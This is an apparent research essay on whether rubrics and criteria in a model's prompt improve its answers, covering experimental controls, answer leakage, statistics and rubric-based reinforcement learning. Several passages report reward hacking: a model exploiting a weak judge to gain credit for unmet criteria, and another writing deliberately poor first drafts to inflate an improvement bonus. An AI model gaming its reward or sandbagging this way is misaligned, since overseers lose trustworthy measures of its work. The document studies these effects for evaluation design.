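The earlier calculus question shows which errors a general principle and a rubric can each correct. Suppose the principle is "Check that each step follows from the one before, and that all statements in the answer agree," and the rubric is the original one, whose four criteria include the final value (e⁴ − 1)/2. The table shows how each applies to three possible drafts.

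| Draft | With the rubric | With the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes u = x² but keeps the limits 0 and 2, and gets (e² − 1)/2 | The model learns that the limits should be 0 and 4, and sees the correct value | The model can fix the draft only if it notices that 0 and 2 are limits for x, not u |
| Uses e^(x²)/2 as the antiderivative and gets (e⁴ − 1)/2 | A literal judge fails the draft on three criteria, so the model may rewrite a correct solution | Nothing needs fixing |
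| Meets all four criteria, then adds that the value is about 53.60 | The draft scores 1.00 despite the error | The model can notice that (e⁴ − 1)/2 is about 26.80 |

The rubric is better for the first draft because its writer foresaw the mistake, and it also makes grading easier. The principle is better for the other two drafts because the rubric's writer hadn't foreseen a different method or a wrong decimal. The principle also can't give away the answer, but it relies on the model to find its own mistakes, which was the weak point of unguided self-critique in mathematics.

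This is also why results on harmlessness may not carry over to reasoning. For the wifi question, a general principle such as removing illegal content tells the model most of what a good reply should do. The model already knows that hacking is illegal and only has to act on it. When the instruction is to remove errors from a calculation, such as an integral, the model still has to find them, which is the hard part.

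### Evidence on specific and general principles

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of text most directly, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wanted to discourage five traits in a model's replies, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They wrote four specific principles for each trait, and nine general principles that all amount to doing what is best for humanity.

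A model used the principles to choose the better reply from each pair, and the researchers trained preference models on its choices. In the clearest comparison, only the principles differed, while the questions and replies stayed the same. The researchers then tested how often each preference model scored the harmless reply in a pair higher than the other.

The specific principles did slightly better on average on the targeted traits and closely related ones. The general principles came close for some traits but were weak on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where they led to the harmless choice in almost 60 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has less to do with what is good for humanity.

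The general principles did better, however, on ordinary harmful replies, such as toxic or dangerous ones, which the specific principles didn't target. This supports the claim that general principles cover cases nobody listed, although the specific ones also worked to some extent on traits outside the original five, such as narcissism.

The general principles were effective only with a preference model of 175 billion parameters, and accuracy dropped sharply at 52 billion. In every case, the same 175-billion-parameter model read the principles and made the choices, and the smaller models only learned from those choices. The drop therefore shows that the smaller models had trouble learning the distinction, not that they can't understand a vague principle.

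Vague principles have another drawback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data. This may favor the views most common in that data, and developers may not notice until people use the model. A specific criterion leaves less room for interpretation, so a disagreement about it is easier to spot.

The closest evidence on reasoning comes from LeVine and colleagues, who tested tool-using programs and found that one fixed list of general criteria gave most of the benefit of task-specific ones. That list was still much narrower than a constitution, because it specified what kinds of mistakes to look for. When Huang and colleagues told models only to review their math answers for problems, accuracy fell. A general text seems to help with reasoning if it identifies where mistakes are likely, even without giving the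 correct answer.

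## Measuring whether the criteria helped

A rubric makes a prompt longer and more specific, and may give away the answer. Any of these could raise a model's score. To separate these effects, researchers can give one model the same questions several times and change only the accompanying text.

### The conditions

The experiment needs a few thousand questions with checkable answers and a rubric for each. The model answers every question under seven conditions, shown here for the earlier calculus question.

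| Condition | What the model reads besides the question |
|---|---|
| No criteria | Nothing |
| General advice | Advice to read carefully and check each step, as long as the rubric |
| Another question's rubric | Criteria for a physics problem, such as using Newton's second law |
| Redacted rubric | The question's own criteria without their results, such as "Rewrites the whole integral, including its limits, in the new variable" |
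| Full rubric | All four criteria, including the value (e⁴ − 1)/2 |
| Correct answer alone | The value (e⁴ − 1)/2 |
| Several attempts | Nothing, but the model answers several times and its most common answer counts |

Any other instructions, such as a request to be thorough, have to be the same in every condition. The next table uses invented accuracies to show what each comparison isolates.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Invented result |
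|---|---|---|
| General advice and no criteria | A longer prompt and a reminder to be careful | 41 − 40 = 1 |
| Another question's rubric and general advice | A list of specific demands, when they are irrelevant | 41 − 41 = 0 |
| Redacted rubric and another question's rubric | Guidance about this question | 48 − 41 = 7 |
| Full rubric and redacted rubric | The results in the criteria | 56 − 48 = 8 |
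| Full rubric and correct answer alone | What the criteria add once the model has the answer | 56 − 55 = 1 |
| Redacted rubric and several attempts | Whether guidance is worth more than extra computation | 48 − 45 = 3 |

In this example, the full rubric gains 16 points and the redacted one gains 8. Guidance adds 7 points when the model lacks the answer but 1 point when it has it, because a model that copies the answer gains little from the method. The effects of guidance and leakage overlap, so no single figure gives the share of the gain that comes from leakage.

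A rubric from another question could also make the model's answers worse if the model tries to follow it. The redacted rubric would then look better than it is by comparison, so it should also have to beat general advice.

The general advice should come in several wordings, in case one happens to work unusually well or badly. For a similar control, *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used a generic prompt and five paraphrases by GPT-5, all longer than the average prompt under test.

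A model can also do the redacting, but its instructions should tell it to remove the results and keep the criteria precise. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes a prompt that removes exact values from criteria, but the prompt also replaces checkable conditions with words like "appropriate", because its purpose is to study how defective criteria affect grading.

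The number of attempts in the last condition depends on how much more text the model reads and writes with the rubric. If it is three times as much, the model should get three attempts without the rubric. Matching the two can change the conclusion. In *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a method for allocating a small model's attempts at programming tasks seemed to gain 6 points, but the gain disappeared when the method and its baseline had the same number of attempts.

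### What controls have found

Irrelevant text can help as much as relevant text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) put French–English vocabulary before English test questions for a small language model trained on French. With the answer template held constant, the relevant vocabulary added 2.33 points and unrelated statements added 2.60. Scores rose by 5 to 9 points on three tasks in a comparison that also changed the template.

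İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a long prompt instructing a coding model to follow the philosopher Karl Popper's advice by trying to refute its own programs. One control prompt kept only the section headings, and another contained general programming advice of the same length as the original prompt. A very small Qwen model wrote eight programs for each of 164 tasks.

| Prompt | Tasks with at least one working program |
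|---|---|
| Task only | 34.8% |
| General advice | 54.3% |
| Headings only | 56.7% |
| Full method | 56.7% |

Almost any structured prompt helped this model, and the method gave no measurable improvement beyond what the headings gave. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote one program per task, scored between 95.1 and 96.9 percent with all four prompts, so there was little room for improvement.

No published study seems to have given an answering model a redacted rubric or a rubric from another question. İşcan's experiment comes closest, but it used the same prompt for every task, and a rubric written for a specific question might work better.

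Bi and colleagues compared three conditions on about 4,000 questions: no criteria, only the factual criteria, and all the criteria. Since the factual criteria normally contain the final result, giving a model only those is close to giving it the correct answer. The comparison can therefore show what process criteria add only for a model that already has the answer.

### Rewriting instructions with and without a rubric

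Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) used a simpler control in *Instruction Quality Matters*. They wanted to improve the instructions in a training set, because vague instructions tend to produce poor answers that teach a model little. GPT-4o scored each instruction from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as clarity and completeness, explained its scores, and then rewrote the instruction to fix the problems. In the control, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions with the same guidance but without the scores and explanations.

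The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of better and worse answers to each set of instructions. The table gives the trained models' win rates in percent on three tests. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Instructions used in training | MT-Bench | Evol-Instruct | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7 | 33.3 | 11.9 |
| Rewritten without rubric feedback | 47.8 | 36.2 | 16.2 |
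| Rewritten with rubric feedback | 47.5 | 41.7 | 19.5 |

Rewriting with the rubric raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.6 points, but the control, rewriting without the rubric, accounted for 4.3 of them, leaving 3.3 attributable to the rubric. On MT-Bench, plain rewriting produced the entire gain. The rubric's own contribution was clearest on Evol-Instruct, where it added 5.5 points.

However, the rubric version also had an extra step in which GPT-4o commented on the instruction before rewriting it. A control in which GPT-4o gave general comments would show whether the seven qualities mattered or whether any feedback would have worked. The experiment also concerns the quality of training questions, so it provides little evidence about how well a model answers when given a rubric.

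### Counting the answers that change

The earlier formula for revising a draft works for any two conditions. Here a is the accuracy without criteria, f the share of wrong answers that the criteria put right, and b the share of right answers that they spoil. Subtracting a from the accuracy with criteria leaves the gain:

gain = (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose a = 0.40, f = 0.30 and b = 0.05. The gain is 0.60 × 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16, and accuracy rises to 0.56. With 4,000 questions, the counts are:

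| | Right with the rubric | Wrong with the rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 1,520 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Wrong without it | 720 | 1,680 | 2,400 |
| Total | 2,240 | 1,760 | 4,000 |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) used such counts to study what happens when a model reads another model's solution before answering. On 500 arithmetic problems, reading a Mistral model's solutions led Llama 3.2 to correct 32 of its 81 wrong answers but change 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Extra text in the prompt can therefore lower accuracy substantially when it comes from a weaker model.

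Researchers need the result for each question to find f and b. Reitich shows this with a test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to math problems and its score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. The scores would be the same whether the review fixed none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17.

Some answers also change by chance. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right, two runs under the same conditions will give f = b = 0.5, although the gain is zero. Running the condition without criteria twice shows how many changes to expect from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this kind of check by comparing two samples from the same model.

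Other changes come from the way a model writes its answer. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) studied models that revise their own answers while a program extracts the final result. If the program can't find a result, it marks the answer wrong, even if the reasoning was correct. In tests of two large models, revision seemed to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from questions where the program could read both the original and revised answers.

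A rubric could have the same effect. A criterion that requires the final value in exact form might only lead the model to state its result more clearly. Every condition should therefore specify the same answer format, and researchers should report how many answers the program couldn't read.

### Sampling error

Small samples can be misleading. In an early test on seven programming tasks, İşcan's Popper prompt beat the plain prompt by 14 points, but on 163 tasks the difference was 0.6 points.

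The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one sample of questions to another. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 4,000 questions and an accuracy of 50 percent, this is √(0.25/4,000) = 0.0079, or about 0.8 percentage points. About 95 percent of samples would give a result within two standard errors, or 1.6 points, of the true accuracy.

A difference between two accuracies is less certain than either accuracy alone. In the worked example, accuracy rises 16 points, from 40 to 56 percent. If each condition used its own set of 4,000 questions, the standard error of that gain would be 1.1 points, because one set might happen to be easier.

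Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the same questions in both conditions and calculating the difference in score on each one. This makes the estimate of the gain more precise because a hard question is usually hard in both conditions, so its difficulty cancels out. Here the difference is 1 for the 720 fixed answers, −1 for the 80 spoiled ones and 0 for the other 3,200. The variance of these differences is 0.20 − 0.16² = 0.1744, so the standard error of the gain is √(0.1744/4,000), or 0.66 points. With a separate set of questions for each condition, each set would need about 11,000 questions to be this precise.

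Comparing results question by question can help more when the effect is small. Suppose general advice fixes 120 answers and spoils 40, a gain of 2 points. The standard error is 0.3 points with this method, but about 1.1 points when researchers use separate sets of questions, which is too large to rule out chance.

Collecting several answers to each question reduces the random variation further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. The smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect between two typical models is about 11 points if they compare only average scores, 8 points if they compare problem by problem, and between 2 and 4 points if they also average over many answers to each problem.

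These calculations treat questions as independent. If several questions share a passage or come from the same exam problem, a model may get them all right or all wrong together. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times larger on one reading test. Verdicts on the criteria in a rubric can be related in the same way. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that giving a judge five examples corrected 54 of its 819 verdicts on chemistry answers and made 32 correct ones wrong. Many of the students' answers received several verdicts each, so the researchers didn't treat the 819 verdicts as independent.

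### Choosing a grader

For questions with one final answer, an answer checker is the safest grader. Bi and colleagues used Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. But a checker also marks a copied answer correct, so it can't replace the redacted condition.

Grading a model with a rubric it has seen mainly measures how well it follows that rubric, as in the beriberi example. It can also reward the use of the right vocabulary. In İşcan's study, a Claude judge graded answers on Popper's method, and the average rose from 4.6 out of 20 with the plain prompt to 14.4 with the full prompt. The judge also gave 10 points to a text that contained only the method's labels and no program. These scores covered only three test cases, but they show that a rubric score can rise a lot without evidence that the programs work better.

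Open-ended questions have no reference answer to check against, so grading them requires criteria that the model hasn't seen. One way to get these is to split each rubric at random, show the model one half and grade its answer on the other. The two halves will still overlap somewhat. For example, an answer that meets the calculus criterion on the limits is also more likely to reach the right value.

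Even when a model hasn't seen the criteria, a judge still has to apply them, and judges are biased. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this using automatic tests of programs as criteria, so they knew the correct verdicts. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97 percent of the time. But it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as met in its own programs as in an unrelated model's. The ratio for most other judges was below 2. On HealthBench's medical questions, this kind of bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

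Hiding the writer's name does little to reduce judges' bias toward their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers showed this bias even when the names were hidden, and showing the names changed it by only about 8 percent.

If a judge is equally generous in every condition, its bias largely cancels when researchers compare conditions by subtracting their scores. Since the same model writes all the answers in this experiment, much of the self-preference should cancel too. A bias that favors one condition is more dangerous. For example, if the judge also wrote the rubric, answers that follow the rubric may sound more like the judge's own.

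Length is the most likely bias of this kind, because a rubric tends to make answers longer. İşcan cites work by Wu and Aji in which judges rated long answers with small factual errors above short correct ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a Gemini judge recognized 70 percent of the replies that were too short but only 14 percent of those that were too long.

Extra text can influence a model even when the text is meaningless. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models trying to persuade other models succeeded 65.8 percent of the time when they included their reasoning. The rate was 62.3 percent when meaningless text of the same length replaced the reasoning, and 70.9 percent when the conclusion was repeated instead. Researchers who use a judge should therefore report the average answer length in each condition and check whether the gain remains among answers of similar length.

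## How the gain changes during reinforcement learning

In the experiment by Bi and colleagues, the gain did not shrink as reinforcement learning made the model more accurate. The formula for the gain also applies to one model at different stages of its training, and by that formula the gain should shrink, because fewer wrong answers remain for the criteria to fix.

### The checkpoint experiment

Bi and colleagues started with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They trained it with GRPO for 400 steps, using an outcome reward, and tested checkpoints along the way. This training didn't use rubrics, so the model never practiced answering with criteria in its prompt.

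The test used about 4,000 other questions from WebInstruct-Verify, which also supplied the training questions. The collection covers subjects from mathematics and physics to finance and history, and every question has a verified answer. The model answered each question with no criteria in its prompt, with only the factual criteria, and with all the criteria. Math-Verify graded only the final answers, so the model got no credit for meeting the criteria.

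Bi and colleagues report "consistent and substantial improvements" from the criteria and that the gain stayed stable as the model improved. They show the accuracies in a graph, but in the text they don't give a figure for the gain or define how much it could vary and still count as stable.

They use the result to justify a training method in which the model revises its best answer against the criteria it failed. But the model wrote no drafts in this experiment, so the result doesn't directly show whether the gain from revision would also stay stable.

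### What leaked answers can explain

Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, may come from copying the correct answer, since the factual criteria normally state it and Bi and colleagues do not describe removing it.

Copying alone wouldn't keep the gain stable, though. If the model copied the leaked answer every time, its accuracy with the criteria would be 100 percent at every checkpoint, so the gain would shrink as its accuracy without them rose. For example, if accuracy without the criteria rose from 40 to 60 percent, the gain would fall from 60 points to 40.

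A stable gain means that accuracy with the criteria rose as fast as accuracy without them. This is possible only if the model still got some questions wrong despite having the answer in its prompt. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model can fail even with the full solution in its prompt. A model with 1.7 billion parameters continued from its own failed attempts at reasoning problems. It reached the correct answer in 37 percent of cases without help, 32 percent with an unrelated solution in its prompt, and 77 percent with the correct solution.

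Leakage could therefore produce a stable gain if the model also got better at using what it reads. But a model that got better at following useful advice could show the same pattern. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to test every checkpoint with redacted criteria.

### How fast the gain should fall

In the earlier example, accuracy without criteria was a = 0.40. The criteria corrected a share f = 0.30 of the wrong answers and made a share b = 0.05 of the right ones wrong, for a gain of 0.16. The table shows how the gain changes when training raises a to 0.60.

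| Accuracy without criteria (a) | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

If f and b stay the same, the gain falls to 0.40 × 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.09. If the criteria no longer turned any right answers wrong, the gain would be 0.12. With b unchanged, the criteria would have to fix 47.5 percent of the remaining wrong answers, instead of 30 percent, to keep the gain at 0.16.

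In practice, f might fall, because training probably fixes the easier questions first. Suppose the model gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong through carelessness, and criteria fix half of these. Another 40 are too hard for it, and criteria fix a fifth of those, so f = 0.30 overall. If training then removes all the careless mistakes, the model gets only the hard questions wrong, so f drops to 0.20 and the gain to 0.05.

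#### Did accuracy rise enough to matter?

A stable gain would be expected if the model hardly improved during training. With f = 0.30 and b = 0.05, each additional point of accuracy lowers the gain by f + b, or 0.35 points. Bi and colleagues report that the model's average over 12 benchmarks rose from 44.6 percent before training to 52.3 percent at the best checkpoint. If accuracy on the 4,000 test questions also rose by 7.7 points, the gain should have fallen from 14.4 to 11.7 points.

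A fall of 2.7 points is easy to miss on a graph, but a careful analysis could detect it. With 4,000 questions, it is about three times the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints' gains, assuming their random errors are independent. But f would only have to rise from 0.30 to 0.36 to cancel the fall, so a small change in f may be enough to explain the result.

The gain should fall further when the criteria leak more of the answer, so a stable gain would be more surprising. If the criteria fixed 80 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 2 percent of right ones, the same improvement in accuracy would lower the gain by 6.3 points, and f would have to rise to 0.93 to prevent this.

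The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so accuracy on them may also have risen by more than 7.7 points. Accuracy on college mathematics problems, one of the 12 benchmarks, rose from 41.5 to 61.2 percent, almost the same change as in the worked example. On another benchmark, about everyday physics, it rose by only 2.5 points. The finding is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy at each checkpoint, how many wrong answers the criteria fixed, and how many right answers they made wrong.

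### What could make the criteria more useful

Training may make the model better at carrying out the steps that the criteria suggest. Given the hint that the integral of x·e^(x²) needs the substitution u = x², an early checkpoint might make a mistake in the algebra, while a later one might complete the calculation correctly. The same criterion would then fix more wrong answers, even though the model also finds more solutions without it. This explanation best supports using rubrics, because guidance and skill would each make the other more useful.

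The model could also become better at following instructions in general. It started as a base model, which may treat a list of criteria as text to continue rather than as requirements. Training on questions and answers could correct this without improving its reasoning about the criteria. Training could also teach the model to state its final answer in a form that Math-Verify can read, which would raise f too if answers written with criteria were harder to read at first. Copying could improve in the same way, as the model learns to end its solution with a definite value.

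#### Evidence that models can learn to use guidance

Several studies have measured how the gain from self-refinement changes during reinforcement learning, mostly in models trained to refine their own outputs. The most direct figures come from *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained a model to generate, check and correct images. Over 1,000 training updates, the share of corrections that succeeded rose from 11 to 38 percent, while the share of correct images that the model damaged fell from 20 to 10 percent.

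These rates matter more than the accuracy of the first attempt. If 60 percent of first images were correct, one round of correction would lower accuracy by 7.6 points at the start of training and raise it by 9.2 points at the end. On a benchmark of 553 prompts, three rounds of correction added 2 points before reinforcement learning and 11 points after it. The model's internal signals of an image's correctness barely changed, which suggests that it became better at fixing errors but not at finding them. A rubric also helps to find errors, so it could be more useful to a model that has become better at fixing them.

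*S²R* (2025) found a similar change in language models that learn to verify and correct their own solutions. Reinforcement learning significantly increased the share of wrong answers that they corrected, whether rewards were given for the final answer or for individual steps.

Models may also need time to learn how to use hints. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), a model given hints during training improved more slowly at first than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but it sped up after about 100 steps and ended with higher accuracy. The paper attributes this to the model initially resisting the hints and then learning to use them, but its evidence is mainly the shape of the accuracy curve.

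#### Evidence against a general improvement

These models were trained to correct their work or answer with hints, while the model that Bi and colleagues tested was trained only to answer questions. Other studies suggest that such training may not carry over.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then to revise the code. In one version of the training, half of the examples rewarded a single answer with no revision. The resulting model repeated its first output in 63 percent of cases, and revision improved its score by an average of only 0.05 percent. Other versions trained revision differently and did much better.

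The same study shows that a gain can grow because first attempts get worse. When the reward included a bonus for improving on the first attempt, the model learned to write extremely poor first attempts, since these left more to improve. Studies that compare gains across checkpoints should therefore report accuracy both before and after refinement.

Reinforcement learning also failed to produce self-correction in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which tested models on mathematics problems in Korean. The researchers gave the trained models wrong solutions to problems from two standard benchmarks, 100 from each, and asked them to find and correct the mistakes. The models had no criteria to guide them. The paper attributes the failure to weak reasoning in Korean before training.

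*RubricEM* (2026) comes closer to testing whether ordinary training helps a model use extra text. It compared two research agents, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and one also trained to reflect on its attempts. When both could reuse experience from earlier attempts, only the agent trained to reflect improved. This makes it less likely that an outcome reward alone would teach a model to use criteria much better, although criteria written for the question at hand are easier to apply than experience from other tasks.

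### What to expect from different rewards

Whether the gain shrinks should depend on what the reward trains the model to do without the criteria. The table gives predictions for four cases, all assuming the model is tested on new questions. The predictions are based on how each kind of training works, not on experimental results.

| What earns the reward | What the model sees in training | Expected change in the gain |
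|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | The question | Falls, unless the model gets better at using criteria |
| A correct final answer | The question and criteria that state the answer | May rise, because copying earns the reward |
| Meeting general criteria that apply to every question | The question | Falls toward zero as the model learns to meet them |
| Meeting criteria written for each question | The question | Falls slowly, because new questions bring new criteria |

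#### Rewarding the final answer

Bi and colleagues' experiment belongs in the first row. The prompts in training contained no answers, so the reward gave the model no reason to learn to copy from them. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), the researchers tried putting the answer in the prompt during training. The model often learned to repeat it without reasoning, which didn't help at test time. Hints that were more direct also worked worse than abstract ones.

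That study also gives some evidence that guidance stays useful late in training. Hints generally helped more when the researchers introduced them after GRPO had stopped improving the model than when they used them from the start. But this comparison measures how well the model eventually performs without hints, not how much a hint in the prompt raises accuracy at each stage.

With an outcome reward, the gain in rubric score may change differently from the gain in accuracy. A model that learns to solve the calculus problem in two lines gets the full reward but may skip steps that the process criteria require. Showing it the rubric would still raise its rubric score by making it write out those steps, even though its answer was already correct. A stable gain in accuracy is therefore more informative than a stable gain in rubric score.

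#### Rewarding the criteria

General criteria are the easiest for a model to learn. If every rubric requires an exact value, the model can learn to give one without being told, and including the criterion in the prompt then adds nothing. *RARE* (2026) observed something similar while training models to write video scripts. The number of original criteria on which all eight answers in a group got full credit grew throughout training, and faster toward the end.

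Such criteria also stop providing a training signal, so *RARE* revises its rubrics during training. Starting from the same checkpoint, models trained on the revised rubric wrote better scripts than models that continued with the old one. But revising the criteria makes it harder to compare the gain across checkpoints. If the criteria get harder as the model improves, as they did in the work by Sheng and colleagues, the gain could stay stable for that reason alone.

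When criteria are written for a single question, training can teach a model only what carries over to other questions. For example, a model can learn to check its limits of integration without learning the correct limits for an integral it hasn't seen. It can also learn to list the symptoms of a disease, but not which nine items a rubric for a new question will require. The gain on new questions should therefore shrink only to the extent that their rubrics resemble earlier ones. On the training questions, it could shrink much further because the model may learn what each rubric contains.

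The results so far fit this prediction. Rezaei and colleagues trained four models with GRPO on rubrics for medical questions. The models' scores rose by 4 to 10 points on new questions from the same collection. Putting the rubric in the prompt raised the untrained models' scores by 43 to 46 points, though on different questions and with a different judge. Rubric training therefore seems to provide only a small part of the gain that comes from having the rubric in the prompt.

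Hou and colleagues saw the same difference within single training runs. They used the method of Zhou and colleagues, in which the model sees part of the rubric early in training and then has to work without it. They trained one Qwen3 model on writing and a larger one on conversation, for 500 steps each. After about 100 steps, the method removed most of the criteria from the prompt, and the average reward collapsed. It recovered gradually over about 400 more steps of training on rubric rewards, but ended below its early level. Hou and colleagues suggest that the sudden change may itself have limited the models, in which case a model trained without criteria from the start might have done better.

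### A stable gain under rubric rewards

A second experiment measured the gain at ten checkpoints during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a rubric written for that question, and this determined the reward. At each checkpoint, the researchers tested the model on 300 new questions from each field, with and without the rubric in its prompt.

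For this test, they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and used the verdicts on which all three agreed. The table gives rubric scores (0 to 100) at four of the checkpoints.

| Training step | Medical, without | Medical, with | Gain | Science, without | Science, with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 75.3 | 51 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 35 |
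| 150 | 35.8 | 81.6 | 46 | 33.9 | 66.9 | 33 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 83.3 | 46 | 34.3 | 68.3 | 34 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 82.2 | 46 | 35.3 | 68.8 | 34 |

The medical gain fell by about 5 points in the first 150 steps and then stayed flat, while the science gain hardly changed. The untrained model scored far higher with the rubric than without it. At every checkpoint, the trained model without the rubric still scored lower than the untrained model with it.

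The medical gain would have fallen by 11 points if the score with the rubric had stayed at 75.3, but that score also rose, so the gain fell by less. Before training, the rubric recovered 67 percent of the points the medical model missed without it, and by the end it recovered 72 percent. In science, this share rose only from 50 to 52 percent. The medical model may have become somewhat better at using a rubric, but most of that change also came early, and each score is based on one answer per question.

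This result weakens the case for treating a stable gain as a sign of better reasoning. The judges graded the answers on the same rubrics the model had seen, and about half the weight in such rubrics goes to specific statements that the answer must contain. A model can raise its score by copying these statements from the rubric. Even so, the gain was almost as stable as the one Bi and colleagues describe. We should therefore expect a large, lasting gain whenever the criteria contain information that training can't supply, whether or not they improve the model's reasoning.

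The two experiments differ in several ways, including the reward, the measure of success and the starting model. Neither included redacted criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues needed answers written with the rubric for another measurement, so they ran their test to check that such answers didn't get worse during training, not to study the gain.

### The self-internalization gap

That measurement is the self-internalization gap, which uses the model's own probabilities to track how far rubric training has changed its ordinary answers. It needs no judge. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculate how likely the same model would be to write each of those answers with the rubric and without it:

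Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

Suppose the average log-probability of the answer's tokens is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. Then Δ is −0.3, and a typical token is e^(−0.3), or 0.74, times as likely without the rubric as with it. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.6, Δ becomes −0.1 and the ratio rises to 0.90. The closer Δ is to zero, the more the model's answers without the rubric resemble the ones it writes with it.

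#### When the model exploits its judge

The researchers compared training runs with two judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of verdicts for medical answers and 76 percent for science answers. The stronger judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

With the weaker judge, the training reward rose until near the end, but the panel's scores leveled off. The model was increasingly earning credit for criteria it hadn't met. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The share of these that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The most common error, in about a third of the cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part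 criterion. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

With the weaker judge, the self-internalization gap (Δ) moved toward zero until about the middle of training, then leveled off or moved away again. With the stronger judge, it kept moving toward zero until the last checkpoint. The correlation between Δ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four runs.

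Developers could therefore use Δ to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with the weaker judge, Δ and the panel's score peaked at the same checkpoint for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Δ peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. Stopping at Δ's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13 percent below the best, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward gave a score up to 1.81 percent below it.

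Results on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, confirmed that the weaker judge caused real losses. With that judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the stronger judge, it reached 31.6 by step 450.

Longer answers do not seem to explain the improvement in Δ, although they could in principle bring it closer to zero if they contained more predictable text. Δ stopped improving only with the weaker judge, even though the medical answers became about four times as long with that judge and less than three times as long with the stronger one.

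#### Probabilities and scores

The self-internalization gap (Δ) can shrink without a similar drop in the rubric gain. Between the first and last checkpoints, the rubric gain fell by only 9 percent of its original size in the medical run with the weaker judge, and by 4 percent in science. Δ averages over every token, while a criterion may depend on just a few. For a question about beriberi, training could bring the structure, tone and safety advice of a model's answer much closer to what it writes with the rubric. If the answer still didn't name the disease, only a few tokens would be affected, but the answer would fail the criteria with the highest weights.

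*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related measure, called hint reliance, to choose hints during training. This measure estimates whether a solution the model found with a hint would also be plausible without one. Rewarding hints with low reliance produced shorter and more conceptual hints. A similar measure for rubrics might help identify criteria that the model can learn from, rather than those that only give it a fact for one question.

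Even when Δ improves until the end of training, the model may be learning a rubric's flaws along with its useful advice. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of questions when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 percent. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

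## Training the model to do without the criteria in its prompt

Most people don't give a model a rubric with their question, and many couldn't write a good one. The model could write its own, but that slows every answer and adds no outside knowledge. If training could make the model answer as well without a rubric as with one, developers would need rubrics only for the training questions, where they have reference answers to draw on.

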